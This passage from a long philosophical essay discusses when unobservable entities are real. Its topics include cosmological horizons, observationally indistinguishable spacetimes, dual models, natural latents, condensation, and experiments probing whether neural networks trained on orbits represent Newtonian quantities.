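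Yudkowsky is right that he could not name either variable. He could still suppose that *something* changes whenever he sneezes and never affects anything else, and in this simulation that would be true. A claim that something exists does not have to pick out one thing, as the Ramsey sentence of the box model shows. The criterion is therefore a better test of whether someone can refer to a particular thing than of whether a claim has meaning. The hidden variables would still be additional invisibles, and he would have no reason to believe in them.

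One reader pointed out that if the universe has finitely many events, some of them must come last and cause nothing. If we removed those from our model because they cause nothing, other events would come last, and we could repeat this until we had removed everything. Yudkowsky replied that we can talk about the last events because they follow the same physics as the events we have observed.

Philosophers have an older causal test, the Eleatic principle, which allows belief only in things that can bring about changes. Its supporters include David Armstrong, Brian Ellis and Hartry Field, but *Can the Eleatic Principle be Justified?* (Colyvan, 1998) finds problems with each argument for it. The photon passes this test because it could still warm a speck of dust far from us. The last events in a finite universe would fail it, although Yudkowsky's criterion allows them.

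Both tests assume that causes are part of the world. Some of Yudkowsky's readers suspected that causation exists only in our models of the world, because the basic equations of physics work almost equally well in both directions of time. If they are right, the causal criterion describes how people connect the parts of their models, and ike could accept it without believing in anything beyond those models.

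### Past the horizon

Astronomers faced this question well before Yudkowsky wrote about his photon. *Cosmological Horizons* (Swinburne, 1966) describes two ways to draw conclusions about regions nobody can observe. If we can see a galaxy now, we can use the laws of physics to predict how it will develop after it passes out of sight. For regions we have never seen, we need the cosmological principle, the assumption that conditions there are broadly the same as here. Yudkowsky's argument about the photon uses the first method. The second is riskier, because we can't work out what lies beyond a galaxy we have seen from the laws that describe it.

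Swinburne also thought it would be paradoxical to define the universe as whatever lies inside the horizon. We believe there is a horizon only because of what we believe about things beyond it. Ike could answer that those things and the horizon belong to the same map. But someone who admits the horizon is real cannot easily deny that there is anything beyond it.

Some claims about unseen regions affect what we should expect to see here. In 1987 the physicist Steven Weinberg considered whether the energy of empty space might differ from one region of the universe to another. Galaxies can form only where it is small, so he argued that observers should expect to find a small value, but probably not zero. In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which a small positive value explains most easily. Carroll thinks it was right to consider the other regions more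 probable after this discovery. He also thinks that a century from now, scientists may still give them a probability between 20% and 80%, because the evidence is so indirect. The mathematician Peter Woit complains in a blog post, also called *Beyond Falsifiability*, that Carroll attacks a straw man and ignores serious problems with research of this kind. We have less reason to believe in these regions than in the photon, because the theories that imply them are far less well tested than the laws of light.

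Even observers beyond every horizon could not tell us everything about the universe. Manchak (2025), in *The Universe Is Unknowable From Within It*, explains a result about spacetimes, which in general relativity are whole universes with all their past and future events. An observer at a given event can see only that event's past light cone, the events from which a signal could have arrived without travelling faster than light. The philosopher David Malament called one spacetime observationally indistinguishable from another if every past light cone in the first has an exact copy somewhere in the second. In 2009 Manchak proved that every spacetime has a different counterpart of this kind, unless it contains an event from which an observer could see the whole spacetime. Such events occur only in universes that allow a form of time travel.

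The proof builds the counterpart, B, from infinitely many copies of the original spacetime, A. We first choose a list of events in A such that every past light cone in A fits inside the past light cone of some event on the list. In the first copy, we cut a slit outside the past light cone of the first event on the list. We then cut a matching slit in the second copy and join the edges crosswise to make a wormhole, so that anything entering one slit comes out of the other. We join the second copy to the third in the same way, with the slit in the third copy outside the past light cone of the second event. Repeating this forever links all the copies into a chain, which is B. The odd-numbered copies preserve every view that anybody in A could have, and the even-numbered ones connect them. Even if all the observers in A pooled everything they ever saw, they could not tell whether they lived in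 A or B.

B is artificial, but Manchak needs it only to show that observations alone can't determine the shape of the universe. B has the same local properties as A, so assuming that the same local laws hold everywhere doesn't exclude it. To rule it out, we would have to assume something about the universe as a whole, such as that the part we see is typical. Manchak distrusts such assumptions because we see so little of the universe. The cosmologist George Ellis compared us to an ant on a sand dune in the Sahara, which might conclude that the whole world consists of dunes.

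The continued existence of Yudkowsky's photon is less doubtful than the shape of the universe, because under local laws the photon keeps going in both A and B, though in B it might travel through a wormhole into another copy. His razor also favours A, because a description of B has to include where the slits are. But no observation in A can confirm that choice, and if we live in a part of B from which no wormhole is visible, we will choose wrongly by following the razor.

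Malament's relation can hold in one direction only. Everything that people in A can see also occurs in B, but some travellers in B could pass through a wormhole and discover that they do not live in A. They would understand the question that people in A could not settle, namely whether they live in A or B. This counts against a verificationist who says there is no real choice between the two.

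## Do two models that predict equally well describe the same things?

People in Manchak's universe A could never discover whether they live in A or B, although the two universes have different shapes. Models of much simpler things can also make the same predictions but differ in what they describe as existing. Suppose a machine prints two bits, X and Y, every second. Each bit is 0 half the time, and the two match 90% of the time.

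In one model, the machine chooses X at random and copies it to Y, with a mistake in 10% of the copies. In another, it chooses a hidden bit H at random and copies H to both X and Y, making mistakes independently and equally often. If e is the chance of a mistake, X and Y agree when both copies are right or both are wrong:

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.9

This gives e ≈ 0.053, so each copy is wrong about 5.3% of the time. The two models then give every pair the same probability.

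| Pair | If Y copies X | If X and Y both copy H |
|---|---|---|
| 00 (and likewise 11) | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.947² + 0.5 × 0.053² = 0.45 |
| 01 (and likewise 10) | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 2 × 0.5 × 0.947 × 0.053 = 0.05 |

Recording more pairs will not help us choose between the two models, and many other models fit the record too. If the copy of H is wrong with probability a for X and b for Y, the pairs agree 90% of the time whenever (1 − 2a)(1 − 2b) = 0.8. When a is 0, H always equals X, so this is the model in which Y copies X.

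Someone who can set a bit by hand can do better, for the same reason that holding the switch still in the sealed box gave information that the lamp's record did not.

| Model | Chance that Y is 1 after someone sets X to 1 | Chance that X is 1 after someone sets Y to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Y copies X | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| X copies Y | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Both copy H | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If neither bit responds to the other, something else presumably connects them, but this test doesn't show that it is a single bit. A hidden dial with a hundred positions could produce the same pairs.

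### Models that agree about every experiment

Physicists have found pairs of models that seem to make the same predictions even about interventions. The best-known cases come from string theory, which no experiment has yet confirmed. In string theory, particles are tiny vibrating strings and space has extra dimensions, some curled up too small to notice. An exact match between two such models is called a duality, and Dawid and Franzmann describe several.

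In T-duality, one model has a dimension that forms a circle of radius R, and the other has a circle of radius 1/R, where the unit is the natural length of a string. A string can travel round the circle, and quantum theory allows it only whole-number steps of momentum. It can also wrap round the circle a whole number of times, like a rubber band round a finger. With n steps of momentum and w turns, the contributions to the string's mass are:

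from momentum: n/R

from winding: wR

In string theory, the square of a string's mass is the sum of the squares of its contributions from momentum and winding, plus a term for its vibration. On a circle of radius 10, a string with three steps of momentum and two turns gets 0.3 from momentum and 20 from winding. On a circle of radius 0.1, a string with two steps and three turns gets 20 from momentum and 0.3 from winding, so it has the same mass. If this correspondence, called T-duality, is exact, the large-circle and small-circle models also match in everything else anyone could measure, and no experiment could show whether the circle is large or small. Another proposed duality matches a string theory that includes gravity with a theory that has no gravity and fewer dimensions.

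Physicists have strong but indirect evidence for these dualities, but no proof. Dawid and Franzmann also give an example from ordinary quantum mechanics, where the match is exact. We can describe a certain system with four energy levels as one undivided object or as two interacting qubits, the quantum version of bits. The mathematics alone doesn't determine whether the system has parts.

Some philosophers respond that realists should believe only what dual models share, which they call the common core. For the string on the circle, the core would include the two whole numbers and the masses, but not which number counts the turns. James Read and Thomas Møller-Nielsen think we shouldn't assume that dual models describe the same reality until somebody has worked out what things they have in common. Sebastian De Haro and Jeremy Butterfield reply that dual models always have a common core and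 that we can always say what it describes. However, the core may contain very little. If we consider only the record of pairs, the models of X and Y may share nothing except the probabilities in the table, which an instrumentalist already accepts.

### Variables that two models must share

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) look for latent variables that any two models with the same predictions must share. They start from Quine's worry that models with very different contents can predict the same observations. But babies learn new words from a handful of examples. Wentworth and Lorell infer that babies narrow down what a word could refer to before they hear it, and in much the same way as the adults around them.

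In a thought experiment, two agents, Alice and Bob, give the same probability to every combination of X and Y but explain the connection between X and Y with different latent variables. Alice wants to be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, meaning that anyone who knew the value of his could calculate hers. She doesn't know which latent Bob uses, so she needs a guarantee that holds for every latent he might use.

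The guarantee depends on two conditions. A latent *mediates* between X and Y if, once we know its value, learning X gives us no further information about Y. A latent is *redundant* if each of X and Y alone determines its value. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets both conditions a natural latent. They assume that Alice's and Bob's latents both mediate, since each agent wants to explain the whole connection between X and Y. They prove that Alice has her guarantee if and only if her latent is also redundant.

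To see why redundancy is enough, suppose that Alice's latent is either 0 or 1:

1. Fix a value of Bob's latent, and let q be the probability, given that value, that Alice's latent is 1.
2. We can calculate Alice's latent from X or from Y, and the two answers always match, because her latent is redundant.
3. Given the value of Bob's latent, X and Y are independent, so the two answers are independent as well. They would therefore differ with probability 2q(1 − q).
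4. They never differ, so q must be 0 or 1. Once we know Bob's latent, Alice's has only one possible value.

The same reasoning works for latents with more than two values.

Alice needs redundancy, which means that her latent must be a function of X alone and also of Y alone. Bob can use X itself as his latent, because once we know X, we can learn nothing more about it from Y. Alice's latent must then be a function of X. Bob could use Y instead, so her latent must also be a function of Y.

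If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each can calculate the other's.

### Temperature

One of Wentworth and Lorell's examples is a gas that has settled to an even temperature in a closed container. Let X be the positions and speeds of all the molecules in one small region, and Y those in another region some distance away. If we don't know the temperature, knowing X helps us predict Y, because fast molecules in one region make fast molecules in the other more likely. Once we know the temperature, X adds almost no information about Y, because collisions have scrambled the details. The temperature therefore approximately mediates between X and Y. It is also very nearly redundant, because a cubic millimetre of air contains about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ molecules, and their average energy gives the temperature to within a few parts in a billion.

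Suppose Bob predicts the two regions as Alice does, and his latent explains the connection between them. We could then calculate the temperature from his latent to a close approximation, even if he has never heard of temperature. His latent can also contain other information.

This may help to explain why physicists kept temperature when they gave up caloric. People who think of heat as a weightless fluid and people who think of it as the motion of molecules both need a variable for what two regions in equilibrium have in common. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use natural latents to check whether a concept is likely to carry over into theories nobody has thought of yet. That would partly answer Stanford's problem of unconceived alternatives, since the proof covers every latent Bob could use without Alice having to list them. But a future theory may change the predictions,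 and the two sides still disagreed about whether caloric existed even though they agreed about temperature.

### Why the two bits share nothing exactly

X and Y have no exact natural latent. Suppose they had one, called L. When X is 0, Y can be 0 or 1, but L has the same value in both cases because X determines L. Y also determines L, so L must have that value whenever Y is 0 and whenever Y is 1. L is therefore constant. A constant can't account for the bits agreeing 90% of the time, so L doesn't mediate between them.

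The hidden bit H mediates, but it isn't redundant, because when X is 1, H is also 1 only 94.7% of the time. Someone who models the machine with H therefore has no guarantee that other people will need H, and someone whose model has Y copying X doesn't need it.

More copies would change this. Suppose the machine prints 22 bits, all copies of H with the same error rate, and we divide them into two groups of eleven. The majority in either group differs from H less than once in 100,000 times. H mediates between the groups exactly and either group almost determines it, so H is very nearly a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell prove that small failures of the two conditions cause only small failures of the guarantee. In their worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two results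 usually match. The second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 about the first result, on a scale where the uncertainty about a single fair toss is 1. The theorem implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves an uncertainty of at most about 0.12 about the first result.

The switch in the sealed box is more like the two bits, because it moves about every ten seconds and we can never be sure of its position from watching the lamp. If it moved only once in a million seconds, we could work out its position at any moment with near certainty from the lamp's behavior in the hundred seconds before, and equally well from the hundred seconds after. An observer who believed the box held a punched tape, and who predicted the lamp equally well, would then need a variable for whether the holes were dense or sparse over a long stretch. This observer and one who believed in the switch would share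 a variable with two lasting values, but would still disagree about what was in the box.

This kind of agreement is therefore not evidence for a particular hidden thing. The guarantee covers only natural latents, which redundancy requires us to be able to calculate from X alone and from Y alone. If X and Y always agreed, their common value would be an exact natural latent whether or not the machine contained a hidden bit. An instrumentalist who accepts X and Y can accept every natural latent between them as a summary.

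### Dividing up the observations

Alice and Bob also have to agree on how to divide what they observe into parts. Suppose Alice describes each pair by X and Y, while Bob describes it by X and D, where D is 1 if the bits match and 0 if they don't. They record the same facts, since either can work out the other's description. But X and D are independent, because D is 1 in 90% of the pairs whatever X is. Bob therefore has no correlation to explain, while Alice may propose a hidden bit to explain why X and Y usually match.

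Nothing in the theorem favours Alice's division or Bob's. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the parts as separate in space or time, which would favour Alice if X and Y came from different places. This preference is sensible, but it is a further assumption about which divisions are natural, much like the one Lewis needed to answer Putnam.

### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable that all the parts share, but some information is shared by only a few of them. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, covers this more general case. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains it with an imaginary information desk. Visitors ask one or more questions from a fixed list, and the answers are in notebooks. The manager labels each notebook with the questions it helps to answer. A clerk fetches every notebook labeled with any of the visitor's questions, and the manager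 wants the clerks to carry as few pages as possible.

Suppose visitors ask about the weather in three towns. One coin toss decides whether the whole region is warm or cold, and a separate toss for each town decides whether it rains there. The weather depends on four tosses, so the desk has to store four bits. The table shows how many bits a clerk fetches under three filing systems.

| Filing system | One town | Two towns | Three towns |
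|---|---|---|---|
| One notebook for everything | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| One notebook for each town | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| One notebook for warm or cold, and one for each town's rain | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Least possible | 2 | 3 | 4 |

A single notebook stores the information compactly, but a clerk must carry all of it to answer a question about one town. With a notebook for each town, the clerk fetches the same fact about the region several times. Eisenstat calls the last system a perfect condensation because the clerk always carries the least information possible.

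Eisenstat proved that two nearly perfect filing systems for the same questions must approximately correspond. For example, a second manager who had never thought about regional weather would still need to record whether the region was warm or cold, and file it where a question about any town would retrieve it. Similarly, two people who condense the same information well should be able to translate between their concepts.

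Demski lists several limits of the theory. Some information cannot be condensed well, even approximately. For example, suppose someone tosses two coins and records how each lands and whether they match. Any two of these three facts are independent, so no notebook could save pages on a question about two of them. But any two also determine the third, so a clerk with a notebook for each fact fetches three bits to answer all three questions when two would be enough. The theory also ignores how much work the clerk does after fetching the notebooks. Finally, its results depend on visitors asking several questions at once, an assumption Demski finds hard to justify except by the results.

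Choosing the questions raises the same problem as Alice and Bob's choice of parts. Demski points out that dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame. In *Condensation and Relevance* (Demski, 2026), he adds that condensation and natural latents both start from a few variables that the agents already share, such as the readings of scientific instruments. The agents have to agree that these variables exist, but they can disagree about their values, and the variables don't have to be observable. So two chemists who both took questions about phlogiston as given could write matching notebooks about it.

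*Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026), a survey of open problems, describes how closely the concepts of two good condensations should match. If the concepts are well separated in both condensations, they pair off one to one. If they are well separated in only one, each concept in that one matches a group of concepts in the other. If they are well separated in neither, each concept still follows from a small number of concepts in the other.

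One of Eisenstat's examples is a person who takes steps to the left or right at random. One observer could summarise the walk by recording the position halfway through, then halfway through each half, and so on, while another could choose different moments. Their variables don't match one to one, but each observer can estimate any of the other's variables from a few of their own. Eisenstat says he would like less artificial examples. He expects ordinary scenes to be difficult, because a tree and its branches are not different enough in size for the theory to separate them cleanly. Condensation has therefore not yet been shown to account for concepts like "tree".

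According to Demski, Eisenstat wants to explain how agents can share concepts without assuming one correct way to represent the world. Demski thinks the current mathematics doesn't reflect this aim, because it gives a correct set of latents when its conditions hold. But "correct" here means the best way to organise answers to the chosen questions, and the latents in a correct set need not all stand for things.

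### Do trained networks converge?

These theorems show when models must agree, but it takes experiments to find out whether the neural networks people actually train do agree. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if their training data and purposes differ. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things.

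Their evidence comes from comparing neighbours, as *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, which we can think of as a point in a space with many dimensions. Researchers give pictures to a vision network and their captions to a language model. For each picture, they find the nearest other pictures in the vision network's space, then count how many of those pictures' captions are also among the nearest to the original picture's caption in the language model's space. This overlap tends to grow as the models become more capable.

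Three studies from 2026 reach different conclusions about this evidence. Gröger and colleagues compared the scores with those for randomly mismatched pictures and captions. Larger models still had more neighbours in common, but a measure based on all the distances together mostly stopped increasing with size. They concluded that models converge only on which things are close together. Koepke and colleagues used larger sets of pictures, found that the overlap fell sharply, and concluded that the shared structure is coarse. The third study, by You and colleagues, connected all the points in each space by the shortest possible network of lines. Many of the same lines appeared in both spaces, which they took as a sign of convergence on a larger scale.

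Shi and colleagues argue that these studies disagree partly because they use tests of different strength. If we stretch all the distances in a space without changing their order, every point keeps its nearest neighbours, but a measure that uses the distances themselves may fall. They also raise a specific doubt about each study:

- Gröger and colleagues took the best score from all pairs of layers before correcting for chance, and the score expected by chance can rise with model size. On a family of language models called LLaMA-1, this correction turned a positive trend of 0.68 into a negative one of −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its direction.
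- In a larger set of pictures, the ten nearest neighbours are closer. Two networks may agree that a photograph of a dog belongs with other dogs, but not on which ten dogs out of thousands are most like it. The overlap stays almost stable if the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the set.
- About 88% of the lines that appeared in both networks simply joined a point to its nearest neighbour, so this test mostly repeats the earlier one.

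Shi and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet settled whether models converge on a whole arrangement of distances. The full Platonic hypothesis is about all the distances, so overlap between neighbours is much weaker evidence than is needed to support it.

Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, offer a different explanation for the agreement that researchers have found. Biologists use "Umwelt" to mean the world as a particular animal perceives it, which for a bee includes ultraviolet patterns on flowers but not the colour red. Bosch and colleagues think a system's representations depend on its senses, surroundings, resources and goals, and that two systems agree to the extent that they share these. Most of the networks studied learned from pictures that people took of places where people live, and many learned to sort objects into categories that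 people had named, so it would not be surprising if these networks resembled each other and us.

Bosch and colleagues argue that many differences between systems are systematic and useful, whereas the Platonic view implies that they are mistakes that will disappear with more data and larger networks. A network that recognises dog breeds picks out different features from one that finds tumours, and neither is a worse model of the world. Bosch and colleagues accept that some representations may be universal, since sight, touch and echoes can all reveal a solid obstacle. They propose testing their view by training networks with senses, data and goals much less like ours, then seeing which ones develop similar representations.

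That experiment would show how far agreement extends, but differences between systems don't show that the things they represent are unreal. The ultraviolet patterns that bees see are as real as the red that people see. Agreement also doesn't show that something exists if the systems agree because they all learned from what people wrote. Language models trained on human writing will probably all have a symbol for Sherlock Holmes, though he never existed. The agreement among Perrin's estimates of Avogadro's number was better evidence that molecules exist, because several of his methods had little in common.

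### Caring about things in a model

People's values also depend on whether their symbols have referents. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) points out that people do not observe most of what they care about. They want their friends to be happy, not just to look happy. Someone may hope that a person who went missing ten years ago has had a good life, and never find out whether they did. In Wentworth's terms, human values are a function of latent variables in people's models of the world.

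Wentworth worries about this because he wants AI systems to help people get what they value. He imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks which they prefer. In one world, a genocide is quietly happening in a distant country. The person doesn't notice it, or notices only when there are mass graves in the news. The AI may conclude that the person wants mass killings kept out of the news. To avoid this mistake, the AI has to aim at the world the person cares about rather than the person's estimate of that world.

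Some people want ghosts to be happy, and merely believing that the ghosts are happy would not satisfy them. If there are no ghosts, an AI trying to fulfill their wish has nothing to make happy. The AI may predict badly if it uses their model of the world, but a better model may contain no variable for the thing they value. The pointers problem is to work out what a latent variable in somebody's model corresponds to, if anything, in the world or in another model.

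Wentworth is more hopeful about trees. An alien with a completely different model of the world could still notice the pattern that trees have in common, because examining one tree helps to predict others. The natural latents theorem makes this idea precise by giving conditions under which a variable in one agent's model must have a counterpart in another agent's model. But the theorem assumes that both agents make the same or nearly the same predictions, and an AI would be useful partly because it predicted better than the person it was helping.

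Natural latents also don't determine which of a person's concerns are about something real. The ghosts' happiness is not a natural latent between two separate parts of the world, because nothing in those parts reveals whether the ghosts are happy. The same may be true of the missing person, who could have left no traces that anyone will find. An AI that ignored every variable without a guaranteed counterpart would ignore the missing person as well as the ghosts.

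## Do the internal states of trained networks stand for things in the world?

Before an AI can serve somebody's wishes about trees, something inside it has to stand for trees. Researchers can investigate this more easily in an artificial network than in a brain, because a network's carriers are numbers in a computer's memory that they can read and change one at a time. If the researchers also generate the data, from a game or a simulation, they know exactly what produced it and can compare that with the network's internal states.

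### The vector grounding problem

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese from nothing but a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Every definition would lead only to more Chinese words, never to a horse or a river. Harnad thought AI programs of the time were in the same position, because they only moved symbols around according to rules. The symbol grounding problem, as he called it, is how to explain how such symbols could mean anything apart from what people read into them.

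Large language models are networks trained to predict the next word in a text. They work with vectors (lists of numbers) instead of symbols. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that this changes the form of Harnad's problem without removing it. They illustrate the problem with a story by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two castaways on separate islands exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers the messages itself. It has never seen a coconut, so its messages about coconuts seem to mean something only to the castaways.

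Connecting the network to a camera may look like the obvious solution. But a network's internal state for a picture of a coconut is one more vector, and we can ask what that vector stands for too. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient. In their view, an internal state stands for something in the world if it meets two conditions:

1. It carries information about the thing because of a causal connection with it.
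2. A history of selection has given it the function of carrying that information.

The conditions combine the causal and functional theories of reference. Language models can meet the first condition through their training text. People who have been to Paris write about it, so the patterns in their words depend on facts about the city. The octopus also meets this condition. The castaways wrote about coconuts because there were coconuts on the islands.

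The second condition is harder to meet. Training changes a network's numbers to make the correct next word more probable, which seems to give its states only the function of predicting words. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore emphasize reinforcement learning from human feedback, a later stage of training that favours the answers people prefer. If people prefer correct answers about Paris, this stage selects states partly for being right about Paris. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that such a model's states can be about the world, not that the model understands anything.

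### Five positions and a sixth

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the debate into five positions and adds his own.

| Position | Does the model capture how words relate to one another? | Do its words refer to things? |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | No | No |
| Inference only | Yes | No |
| World models | Yes | Yes, because its internal structure is similar to the world's |
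| Chains of speakers | Yes | Yes, because its words come from people who used them to refer |
| Chatbots only | Yes | Only after training on human feedback |
| Søgaard's own | Yes | Yes, through structure for some words and chains of speakers for others |

He thinks the first position amounts to the second. A language model is too small to memorise most of its training text, so it has to work out missing words from what it has learned about the other words. For example, having learned that cars are vehicles helps it fill a gap in a sentence about buying a car.

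For the third position, Søgaard cites experiments in which researchers treated the word vectors of two languages as two clouds of points and matched the clouds by their shape. This produced a bilingual dictionary without any translated text. He says such experiments support "weak" referential semantics, in which a model's words line up with some other representation of the world. "Strong" referential semantics would connect them with the world itself. The distinction matters because two models' entries for Sherlock Holmes could also line up perfectly, even though he doesn't exist.

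Søgaard objects to the fifth position, which he attributes to Coelho Mollo and Millière. Suppose a language model is so good that training on human feedback changes none of its weights. The models before and after this training are identical, yet on that position only the second would refer to anything. Since people copy models all the time, some copies would have meaning and others wouldn't, depending on how they were made. This is odd, but a causal theorist has already accepted something similar about Putnam's Twin Earth.

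A more serious objection is that training on text can't settle whether a state's function is to track coconuts or to track how people write about coconuts. Either kind of state would lead to the same predictions, so training would favour them equally. The same difficulty arose with the program that learned the box model from flashes alone. Human feedback helps only when the people giving it check the answers against the world. If they just prefer answers that sound right to them, training selects for those answers.

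This objection still allows a modest kind of reference. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) suggests that language models may have derivative reference, which they inherit through language. A model's "Napoleon" would then refer to the man because the people who wrote its training text used the word to refer to him, while its "phlogiston" would refer to nothing. On this view, a model can't gain a referent for a term merely by learning to use the term as people do. This seems the most defensible view for models trained only on text.

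Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, objects that Coelho Mollo and Millière's two conditions are only another description, and that a description of grounding does not ground anything. Putnam made the same objection to causal theories of reference, and Lewis's reply also works here. Coelho Mollo and Millière propose that a network's states refer if they have the right causes and history, whether or not anyone describes them.

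### A network that predicts planets

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions without knowing what kept them in orbit. Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity that also applies to tides and falling apples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learned to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law.

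Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems, each with up to ten planets moving around a sun according to Newton's laws. They recorded the positions at regular intervals, a week apart in half the systems and six months apart in the rest. They assigned each coordinate to one of 7,000 numbered bins, each about two million kilometres wide. This produced 20 billion tokens, the items that the network reads, none of which represented a mass, a speed or a force. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next token. It had 109 million adjustable numbers.

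On solar systems it had not seen, the model's predictions had an R² above 0.9999. R² measures the share of the variation in a quantity that predictions account for, and 1 is perfect. When the model predicted one step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that always predicts no movement.

In Newton's theory, the state of a system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies, which determine what happens next. To find out whether the network relied on this state, Vafa and colleagues used a method they call an inductive bias probe. It examines the network's inductive bias, the way it generalises from a few examples.

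The researchers also tested the method on a simpler case. A counter moves left, moves right or stays put on a row of five squares, and a network learns to predict its moves. The researchers then label each square 0 or 1 at random and train the network further on 100 sequences of moves, each paired with the label of the square where the counter ends up. If the network keeps track of the square, it should give the same label to two different sequences that end on the same square, even if only one of them was in the further training. Sequences that end on different squares should often get different labels. The researchers repeat this with 100 sets of random labels, starting from the original network each time, because the network might do well on a single set by luck.

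For the planets, the labels were numbers calculated from the Newtonian state. Vafa and colleagues compared the network with an "oracle", a simple predictor that was given the true state. The network often made similar predictions for systems in very different states and different predictions for systems in very similar ones. It had learned to predict the orbits, but it did not generalise as we would expect if it relied on the Newtonian state.

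### Five laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues also trained the network further to predict the force on a planet. Newton's law makes this an easy calculation for anyone who has the state:

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them. For our solar system, the researchers gave the network the correct force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the force at the rest poorly.

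In a larger test, they used about 10,000 simulated systems and included two correct forces from each system on which they would test the network. Those two forces were a real help. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so the network could not have worked out the mass from the positions. Then they ran a program that searches for a short formula to fit the network's answers. They did this for five random samples, and got five different formulas, including these two:

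F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

Under the first formula, the pull on a planet would be the same at any distance from its sun. The oracle's answers gave Newton's law in all five samples, so the task was possible given the right state.

We shouldn't read these formulas as laws that the network had stored, because the search program could combine only a few operations, including sines and cosines, and had to return some formula however irregular the network's answers were. The variation in the formula from sample to sample is better evidence, and it suggests that the network was not applying any single law. Vafa and colleagues think the network relied on many separate rules of thumb that worked for predicting positions but did not carry over to forces.

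### From Kepler to Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of this failure to how the network received its data. At the start of training, each of the 7,000 bins had its own random vector, so the network had no information that bin 3,000 was next to bin 3,001. It had to learn the layout of space from the orbits. When Liu and colleagues examined the network that Vafa and colleagues had released, they could recover a bin's position from its vector with an R² of only about 0.86. The recovered positions for a circular orbit formed four blurred clouds. A network that represents distance so badly can hardly calculate a force that depends on distance.

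Liu and colleagues changed three things in a simpler simulation, with one planet moving around a fixed sun:

- **Coordinates.** They reduced the number of bins, or gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, so that nearby places had similar inputs.
- **Noise.** With ordinary numbers, small errors built up from step to step until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random errors to the past positions during training taught the network to correct for them.
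- **Memory.** They varied how many past positions the network could use.

The first two changes improved the predictions but did not lead the network to Newton's approach. That depended on the amount of memory. Liu and colleagues tested whether they could recover various quantities by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's internal states.

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
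|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

With a long memory, the network seems to have fitted an ellipse to the past positions and continued the curve, as Kepler might have done. With only two positions, it calculated something very close to the force. A standard approximation from mechanics shows why:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

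Take a planet on a circular orbit that is now at (1, 0) and was at (0.980, −0.199) one step ago. In the simulation's units the time step is 0.2, and the sun's pull gives the planet an acceleration of (−1, 0). The formula puts the planet next at (0.980, 0.199), which is correct. Without the last term it would be at (1.020, 0.199), on a straight line. A network with two positions already has everything in the formula except the acceleration, so it can hardly predict well without calculating it. (Every sun in this simulation had the same mass, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position.)

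The network with the longer memory made better forecasts, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to errors. Choosing between the two networks by predictive accuracy would therefore have favored the one whose states revealed the force less clearly. Accurate prediction was compatible with a muddle of rules in the first experiment and with either Kepler's or Newton's approach in the second, so it did not determine which hidden quantities a network represented. Those depended on the form of the data and on how much of the past the network could use.

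The network with the longer memory still represented something real, because the orbits were ellipses. Liu and colleagues speculate that the difference will matter in unfamiliar situations, where a fitted ellipse may no longer apply but the law of force still does. This is plausible, since the rule for the lamp likewise failed when somebody held the switch.

These experiments also leave open what larger models represent. Both used fairly small networks that saw only positions, whereas a large language model's training text states Newton's law many times. Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on three language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, they gave the models 450 positions and ten values of the force, and asked for the remaining values. Most of the answers were poor, but the prompt called the forces "outcomes" without saying what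 they were, so a model that could state Newton's law might still have failed to apply it. The result is therefore weak evidence about those three models, and even less informative about their successors.

### Does the network use what a probe finds?

The weighted sum that Liu and colleagues used is an example of a linear probe. Researchers adjust a probe's weights until its output matches the quantity they are looking for. A successful probe shows that the network's internal state contains the information, but not that the network uses it. Similarly, a forester can tell a tree's age from its rings even though the tree doesn't use that information.

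Suppose a network stores a planet's coordinates x and y as two numbers and uses each separately. A probe can recover x + y perfectly by giving both numbers a weight of 1, and it can recover x − y or 3x + 7y by changing the weights. The network never calculates any of these combinations, but a researcher who looked for one of them would report that the network represents it. Vafa and colleagues make the same point about whole systems of states. If a probe can recover several of them from the same network, it can't show which one the network relies on.

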